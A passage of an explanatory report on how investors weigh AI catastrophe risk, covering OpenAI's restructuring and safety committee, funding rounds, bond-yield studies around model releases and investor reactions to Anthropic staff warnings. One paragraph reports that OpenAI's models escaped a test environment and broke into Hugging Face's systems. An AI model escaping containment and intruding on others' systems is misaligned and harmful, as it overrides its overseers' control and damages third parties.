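| Directors' duty on other matters | Mission comes first | Balance the mission, shareholders and people affected |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End when the nonprofit's board declares AGI | End when experts verify AGI, or in 2030 |

Removing the cap makes the most difference if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. Suppose an investor whose returns were capped at 10 times the investment put in $1 billion, and the stake grew to $50 billion. Under the old terms, the investor would have kept $10 billion and the nonprofit would have received $40 billion. Now the investor would keep the full $50 billion. The Foundation gains from such growth only through its own shares and the warrant.

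It is hard to judge whether the nonprofit received a fair price. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, Rose Chan Loui of UCLA Law inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits. At a valuation of $157 billion, that share would have been worth at most $78.5 billion. But the nonprofit also gave up part of its authority over the business, and that authority has no market price.

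Microsoft gained in other ways too. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025), nearly twice what Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth at the time. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's research rights now end early only if an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide this alone.

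The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to object. For as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors.

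On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation. *Not For Private Gain* had warned earlier in 2025 that without such a clause the directors would no longer have to put the mission first.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all of the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one other director was to sit only on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a reduction in its own powers.

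These controls depend heavily on the people who hold them. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and they can give up the special shares.

Evidence from 2026 partly answers Weissman. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

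In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether the committee had known about earlier escapes. OpenAI later paused some of its training, but Not For Private Gain considers the incident a sign that the company may not be putting the mission first on safety, which its charter requires.

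### Share sales and listing plans in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would have shrunk from 26% to about 22%. That stake would be worth about $190 billion, close to the figure of nearly $200 billion that Not For Private Gain gave in September.

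Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Altman then ruled out a 2026 IPO for OpenAI, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic fears were easier to talk about than present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a chance to sell.

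The delay would be a costly signal of concern only if OpenAI could otherwise have listed on good terms. Its fundraising soon cast doubt on that. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in mid-September investors were offering to buy shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, and by the end of October had lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Reports differ on whether that valuation includes the new money, but the difference is less than 2%.

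In *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, Dina (2026) reported that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The Nasdaq index dropped 2.9% on the day of the deadline. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) links the fall to doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips will pay off. None of these reports mentions fear of a catastrophe as a reason for investing less.

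The valuation shows no sign of such fear either. It is $1.25 trillion, slightly more than investors were offering in the week after Coxon's warning and 47% more than the valuation in March. Investors might have paid still more without the warning, but these figures don't show that.

The investors likely to contribute the most come from the United Arab Emirates and include the state fund MGX. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, so these investors may want more than a financial return. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest.

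According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by 2 December, and its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. The funding round remains open. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, expects the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the IPO in the first half of that year.

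### Whether the investors doubted the danger

An investor can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still want uncapped shares. Suppose a venture fund sees a one-in-ten chance that its stake will grow thirtyfold and otherwise expects to lose everything. On average, it triples its money. If its return is capped at nine times its investment, it gets back an average of 90 cents per dollar and should not invest.

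If the fund also believes there is a 25% risk of extinction before any payout, its average return falls to 2.25 times its investment without the cap and about 0.68 times with it. The uncapped share is still worth 3.3 times as much as the capped one, as before. A fund that believed Amodei's highest figure would therefore want the cap removed just as much as a fund that rejected it.

It is just as ordinary for investors to want a predictable board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors put tens of billions of dollars of value at risk within a few days, without giving a reason investors could assess. Even an investor who feared AI would want to know on what grounds the board might do this again.

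The terms that investors accepted support the same conclusion. They bought shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety, and whose safety committee can stop a product from going on sale. An investor determined to remove every obstacle to profit would have fought these terms first. Some may have accepted them only because they expected the committee not to intervene, and the overlap between the boards gave them reason to expect that. Investors had already committed most of this money by the time Kolter testified about the delays.

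These changes still do not show investors acting on the risk estimates. Two elected officials secured the safety terms, under pressure from critics, and no investor is publicly known to have asked for them. The conditions investors attached to their money in 2024 and 2025 concerned the company's structure and the form of their shares. This behavior is equally consistent with investors doubting the danger, believing in it but seeing no gain in acting alone, or considering only what could cost the company money.

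The planned IPO will test these terms again. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contractual rights will remain in place afterward. If buyers demand that OpenAI weaken those powers, the usual reasons for wanting uncapped shares will not explain that demand.

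## Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Investors' fear of extinction may not show in share prices, because optimism about growth can offset it. Government bond yields avoid this problem, at least in standard theory, because expecting either explosive growth or extinction pushes them up. Economists have therefore looked for signs in the bond market that investors take extreme predictions about AI seriously. They have found that long-term yields are far too low for most investors to be expecting explosive growth soon, and that yields tend to fall when AI companies release new models. It is harder to tell from either finding whether investors expect a catastrophe.

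An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it to the end, so the yield falls when the price rises. The US government's ordinary bonds are called Treasuries. It also sells inflation-protected bonds, called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

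### Why doom and abundance should both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates rise when many people expect to become much richer or to die soon. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people think like this, they save less and borrow more, so governments and companies that need loans have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings.

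The simplest version of this argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years. Extinction risk adds to ρ. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives a real rate of 31%.

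The extinction risks that AI leaders have suggested would have a much smaller effect. A 25% risk over 20 years, or 1.44% a year, would raise the real rate by about 1.4 percentage points if everyone believed in it. A 10% risk over ten years would raise it by about one point.

In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He considers it far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth within a few decades, but says that an expectation of even 5% growth would be hard to detect. Long-term rates had risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation.

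A rise of that size could easily hide 1.4 points of extinction risk. The formula can't isolate that risk either, because economists use values of σ between 0.2 and 2, so at 1% growth the growth term alone could be anything from 0.5 to 5 points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), who first set out the argument in *AGI and the EMH*, concluded from low rates that investors expected neither AI-driven abundance nor AI-driven extinction within 30 years, unless the market was badly wrong. Their conclusion is convincing for explosive growth and near-certain extinction, but much less so for a one-in-four chance of extinction.

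### The evidence on saving, and the objections

Chow and colleagues checked the link with growth by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the same period. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a larger sample, drawn from a survey of 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields.

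In the smaller sample, which used inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth in gross domestic product was associated with a real interest rate 0.60 points higher. In the larger sample, the rate was only 0.19 points higher. Expected growth explained 21% to 27% of the variation in rates in the smaller sample and about 1% in the larger one. The positive relationship agrees with the theory, but interest rates move mostly for other reasons. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or different measures of inflation, found a modest or negative relationship.

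No comparable test exists for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learn they will probably live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expecting extinction should have a stronger effect, because extinction would leave no children to save for.

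Uncertainty about AI could instead lower interest rates, because a worker who thinks AI may either make them rich or take their job has a reason to save for the bad case. Growth might also leave the desire to save unchanged if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps leading to new things worth buying. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise interest rates in such cases, but point out that extinction risk still would.

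Another objection is that even the direction in which AI moves interest rates depends on assumptions about how people will share the gains. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumed that households' share of the future AI workforce would depend on their wealth when the AI arrived, and found that this would raise interest rates substantially beforehand.

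### What happened around 30 releases

The level of interest rates reflects everything that affects the economy, so Andrews and Farboodi measure how bond yields change around the release of new AI models, when investors are likely to learn something about AI in particular. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025, on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

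Treasury yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) around the release of new AI models, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, so investors may have heard the news in advance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

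To estimate how often yields would fall this much by chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year, and measured the movements around those. In another test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the yields backwards and forwards in time by up to 199 trading days. This avoids assuming that release dates are random, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because there is not yet enough later data.

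They also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to judge whether a release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. More than 1,900 people had forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13.

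The table gives the probability of seeing movements at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Each window includes the given number of trading days before and after the release.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
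|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields clearly fell only around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The size of the change in forecasts also mattered in the 15-day window, where its rank correlation with the change in yields was 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries. In the 30-day window, the correlation was weak and not significant.

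No single release accounts for the fall in yields. This was a concern because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model. Leaving out two or three dates can make the fall statistically insignificant but does not eliminate it. At long maturities, the fall remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Corporate bond yields fell much as Treasury yields did, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern.

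### How large a change in beliefs this would require

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields. They assume that people can insure against every risk, so one typical investor can represent everyone. As in the Ramsey rule, this investor demands a higher real yield when they expect faster growth or a higher probability of an extreme outcome.

Here, "extreme outcome" means either extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. The term covers both because they affect bond prices in the same way, as they do share prices.

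In the model, the average release lowers long-term real yields by 0.098 percentage points after ordinary movements are subtracted. If beliefs about extreme outcomes explain the whole fall, the annual probability investors assign to those outcomes dropped by 0.098 points per release. If growth explains all of it, expected annual growth dropped by 0.049 points. The growth figure is half as large because the model assumes a risk aversion of 2, at which each point of growth adds two points to the yield. A mixture is also possible. Greater uncertainty about growth would have changed the pattern of yields across maturities, but Andrews and Farboodi find almost no sign of such a change.

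Their estimates have changed considerably since Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, first reported the pattern:

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases in the average | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Period | 2023–24 | 2023–24 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
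| Fall in annual probability of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.132 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |
| Or fall in expected annual growth, per release | 0.066 points | 0.104 points | 0.049 points |

Andrews and Farboodi have also changed their interpretation. In the first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they suggested that new models may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. In 2026, they say their data cannot settle why yields fell. They still think that AI releases would hardly move government bond prices unless investors took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution drew nearly the opposite conclusion when it introduced the September version, answering the question in the paper's title with "No".

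Adding up the 30 releases shows why they are cautious. In total, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is well over half of normal American growth, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. That probability must therefore have started at 2.93% or more, which amounts to at least a 26% chance over ten years and 45% over 20. Investors would have had to start with very strong beliefs about doom or abundance, then abandon much of them while AI was advancing faster than many forecasters had expected.

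Extreme outcomes also cannot be the whole explanation, because a change in their probability should not affect the relative price of two bonds that pay on the same date. Around the releases, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS. The change was marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and clearer at longer ones. It suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

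### Other reasons for yields to fall

Good news about AI may simply make the US government a safer borrower, as Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

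The three economists estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account. Around the 17 releases they examined, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. By their estimates, investors could have caused that fall by raising their growth expectations by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per release. This is far more plausible than a collapse in expected growth. However, the gain to bondholders would disappear if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

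Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US government default. If the debt had become safer, the insurance should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern. But their data cover only five-year contracts, and much of the benefit might come later.

Another possibility is that AI makes rich households richer, and that they save most of the gain. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom in which these extra savings push interest rates down. In Maresca's 2026 model, the owners of AI shares gain, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds fear for their wages and want to save more. In both models, yields can fall even though investors expect AI to make the economy much richer.

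None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the others.

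*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 47 models released from late 2022 to 2025. Of these, 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and 24 were closed. Long-term bond yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by roughly 10 around the median open one. Across all the models, the effect was about zero.

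Open and closed models use similar technology, so a general hope or fear of AI does not easily explain the opposite reactions to their releases. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which is hard to reconcile with the importance Andrews and Farboodi give to that split. In some of his tests, the rise in yields around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, but the difference between open and closed releases is more robust.

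Fear of catastrophe could explain this difference. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, consider open releases especially dangerous because users can remove a model's safeguards and its maker can't withdraw it. Investors who agreed would become more worried after an open release, and yields would rise. But yields could also rise without anyone becoming more afraid, if open models spread the economic benefits more widely or led more companies to borrow money for their own computers.

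### AI-risk news and share returns

Researchers can also use share returns to test whether investors want compensation for particular AI risks. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk for *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). She used software to group the articles by topic and matched the topics to an existing classification of AI risks. She then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with each kind of news, and tested whether the most sensitive shares later earned higher returns.

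Only news about misinformation risk had a reliable effect on share returns; news about privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm did not. The shares most sensitive to misinformation news earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for standard sources of risk. This result held in all 30 versions of Shen's main regression.

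"Misinformation" is a misleading name for what investors were reacting to. The measure comes from a single topic and peaked with news about regulation, such as the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen therefore interprets the extra return as compensation for uncertainty about AI policy. This interpretation fits the fourth possible explanation for investors' behaviour, that they attend to AI risk where it could cost a company money.

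Shen's study does not test whether investors fear catastrophe. Her classification has a category for the safety and failures of AI systems, but the matching procedure gave it no weight, so she could not estimate its effect on returns. Her sample includes articles about extinction, among them one on a "godfather of AI" who remained concerned about it. Measuring such news separately would probably not have helped much, because extinction would harm the shareholders of every company alike.

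### What bonds reveal about fear of catastrophe

Yields fell around releases of closed models, most clearly when forecasters came to expect general AI sooner. They should have risen if new models had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, so this is evidence against a large increase in fear. A small increase could have gone unnoticed. If everyone raised their estimate of extinction within ten years from 10% to 11%, the real interest rate would rise by only about 11 basis points, which safer government debt or extra saving by the rich could cancel out.

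The fall in yields is not good evidence that investors became less afraid of extinction either. They may instead have come to think abundance was less likely, or changed their minds about inflation or the government's finances.

The level of interest rates is more useful for telling the four explanations apart. Investors who believe in the danger but see no point in boycotting AI companies, or who think the upside is worth the risk, still have a reason to save less and spend more now. Unlike a boycott, spending more benefits them whatever other investors do. If most savers were highly confident that AI would kill everyone within a couple of decades, real rates should be far above 2.75%, even if none of them could prevent it. Rates are not that high, which suggests that most savers doubt it or have not thought about it.

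That conclusion does not extend to the people who finance frontier AI companies. The US government's debt is worth about $32 trillion, and pension funds, banks and foreign central banks hold much of it. A few thousand technology investors could all believe Amodei's estimate and spend accordingly without visibly moving the yield on that debt.

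## What investors said and how they voted when warned of catastrophe

In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. When Axios asked four market professionals for their reaction, they talked mostly about revenue, security failures and government interference. Some investors take the risk of extinction seriously, and a few invested in Anthropic for that reason. Shareholders of the large listed technology companies have also voted on AI risks, but much more ordinary ones.

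### The warnings from Anthropic staff

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

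Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but fears what may happen once AI systems help to build increasingly capable successors.

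Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In the same post, he explained that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Investors who see no gain in acting alone would reason the same way. Many AI researchers would welcome a restraint that applies to every company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

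Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees must stay for six before any shares vest, he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening warnings made all AI companies look more valuable, but he had just called OpenAI irresponsible, which makes that motive seem less likely. His resignation suggests that he means what he says, although he could still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe.

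Investors who followed the subject had heard similar numbers for years. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. An investor who had already taken such estimates into account had little reason to change course because of Hubinger's estimate. The lack of a strong reaction in September is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that investors disbelieved it.

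### What analysts and money managers told Axios

*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes four people. Two are analysts, who study companies and talk to investors but do not make the investments themselves. Naveen Sarma of S&P, best known for its credit ratings, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said the question of whether a company might end civilization does not necessarily come up in his meetings.

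Sarma's answer fits investors who doubt the danger, because those who took it seriously could easily have asked an analyst about it. But investors who believed in the danger and thought nothing could be done might also have stayed silent, since a credit analyst's opinion on extinction would be of little use to them.

Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue, given how fast these companies had grown. He argued that danger could be good for business, because if AI models are powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments that once had a choice will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought the attention was useful for a company about to present itself to IPO buyers.

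This argument concerns the part of the risk that affects the company's finances, except that here the risk raises profits. It holds for cyberattacks, because a bank that fears AI hackers may well pay for AI that finds security flaws in its software. It doesn't extend to a superintelligence that nobody can control, because defensive spending wouldn't help and the revenue would stop along with everything else. Singh also assumes that governments respond to danger by buying more AI, when they could restrict it instead.

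A third analyst, Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook, gave a more detailed answer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He called AI systems going rogue a real investment risk but treated it as an operational problem that grows as AI agents gain more autonomy and access to real systems. He expected it to reach shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. He also told investors to check whether stronger safeguards could delay Anthropic's products or limit what it earns from its best models. He therefore counted both accidents and the measures against them as possible costs, as an investor concerned only with financial harm would.

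The two investors in Peck's article gave different answers. Paul Kedrosky said investors were "all over the map". He said some fear that talk of doom will backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders. The US government had set a precedent in 2025 by acquiring about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

If a government took new shares amounting to 10% of an AI company and paid nothing for them, existing shareholders would lose 10% of the value of their holdings. A 10% risk of extinction would lower the value by as much, but selling in time protects an investor only from the dilution. Investors therefore have good reason to spend more effort on the political danger, even if they consider both equally likely.

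Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger, but he worried far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He had in mind something like the faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks and recovered within a year, so an investor who foresees such an event can profit from it.

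Malek gave no probability for extinction, so he may doubt the estimates or may see no way to use them. His stated priorities fit an investor who acts only on what could cost the company money, and so does Kedrosky's account of other investors. Peck concluded that investors can do little about the end of civilization because it is hard to hedge, but none of the people she quoted gave this as their reason for ignoring it. No one said they believed the estimates and considered the upside worth the risk.

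Four people are far too few to represent the market. The article also does not say whether Kedrosky or Malek had invested in Anthropic, which was still private at the time. Its existing shareholders had been complaining about something else.

### Whether investors asked Amodei to stop talking about doom

In August 2026 an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, described investors urging Amodei to say less about AI destroying the world and more about how it makes money. The article, which came from the technology outlet QbitAI, cites no source for this. Its anecdotes closely match those in an earlier article by The Information, a subscription technology news site.

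The original article, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), reports that Amodei wrote memos at OpenAI on a computer with no network connection and printed them out. In the Chinese version, he writes them by hand. The change to the complaints is more important, because the original attributes them to several different groups of people.

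The phrase "stop scaring everyone" came from an unnamed fund manager who had met with Anthropic. Weinberg and colleagues use it to describe what some major money managers wanted before the IPO, and they explicitly connect it to Amodei's warnings about existential risk. Amodei hoped these money managers would buy shares. Weinberg and colleagues do not identify the fund manager as an existing shareholder.

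Existing investors did complain in private chats, but about Amodei's support for more AI regulation. They thought it was hurting Anthropic and the wider technology industry, and said they had little influence over him. Others objected that he ignored advice on major threats to the business, including his dispute with the Pentagon.

At a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, an Anthropic director proposed changing the company's message with a campaign to emphasize the good AI could do, for example in discovering drugs. Amodei refused, saying that "the stakes here are more existential". Anthropic later ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

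The Information's reporting therefore supports a narrower claim than the one that spread. At least one potential buyer wanted fewer warnings of catastrophe, some existing shareholders wanted less campaigning for regulation, and neither seems to have changed Amodei's behaviour. The article does not name the investors who complained or say how many there were.

The complaint about regulation is more informative, because investors who believed in the danger but felt powerless to act alone would probably have welcomed regulation. These investors opposed it, or at least opposed Amodei's advocacy of it. They may have doubted the danger, judged fast progress worth the risk, or thought mainly about the value of their shares.

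Their financial objection has some basis in Amodei's description of his proposals. He wrote in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He acknowledged that slowing the best models while others catch up would hurt the frontier companies' business. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

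Amodei was replying to Gavin Baker, a technology investor who had criticized him on the podcast *All-In*. Baker blamed Amodei for adding to the public's hostility towards AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres, and called on him to present a more positive picture (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker worried about the effect on AI companies' business and on American leadership in the technology. Amodei answered that warnings were not the main cause of the public's distrust and that a glitzy marketing campaign would not cure it. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

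Investors who want Amodei to be quieter may still believe him. A shareholder who privately put the risk at 25% would earn more from the IPO if other buyers had never heard that figure. Baker's arguments are about the warnings' effect on the industry, so they would apply whether or not the warnings were true.

Some investors also had good reason to think that Amodei was sincere. One who had dinner with him in 2023, while he was raising $750 million, told Fortune (2026) that Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the risks and that he was visibly scared. This investor thought that large language models could never succeed unless people trusted them, so they may have seen Amodei's fear as a commercial advantage. According to Weinberg and colleagues, another investor noted an unusual risk to his own return before putting money into Anthropic. He did not think that Amodei actually cared about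 making money.

### Investors who put money in because they were afraid

Anthropic's early backers included people who had worried about AI for years, among them Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. Tallinn was sceptical about the danger until a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He was an early supporter and director of DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million.

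Tallinn told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". A new company needs a certain amount of money and will take it from somebody. If the investor fears a catastrophe, the founders face less pressure to put profit first and may listen to the investor's concerns. Tallinn argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries, and did not take one himself.

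Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation", because another competitor could make everyone move faster. By 2023 he had concluded his plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed it. He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious of the companies he had seen, but was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

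He has since defended his decision to invest by saying that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same money from venture funds. If he is right, refusing would not have stopped the company, but investing also gave him limited influence, because founders with plenty of other offers do not have to accept a worried investor's conditions. Any influence he had probably shrank as Anthropic grew and later investors put in billions.

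Tallinn's other argument is that he gives his profits to AI safety work. He expects that work to need the most money if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies would gain the most. For example, a donor might expect $10 million in AI shares to become $500 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it is slow. This reasoning can justify owning the shares even for someone who wishes the companies did not exist, provided that the donations reduce the danger by more than the investment adds to it. Tallinn accepts that it is hard to know whether they do.

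Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, instead turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also feared that owning the shares would bias his judgment. When someone later estimated that he had missed a return of about 350 times the investment, he said he did not regret his decision. Refusing cost him far more than a remark to a journalist would have, and it is the clearest case of an investor acting on the risk. It did not affect Anthropic's valuation, because other people supplied the money.

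### Venture investors who reject the estimates

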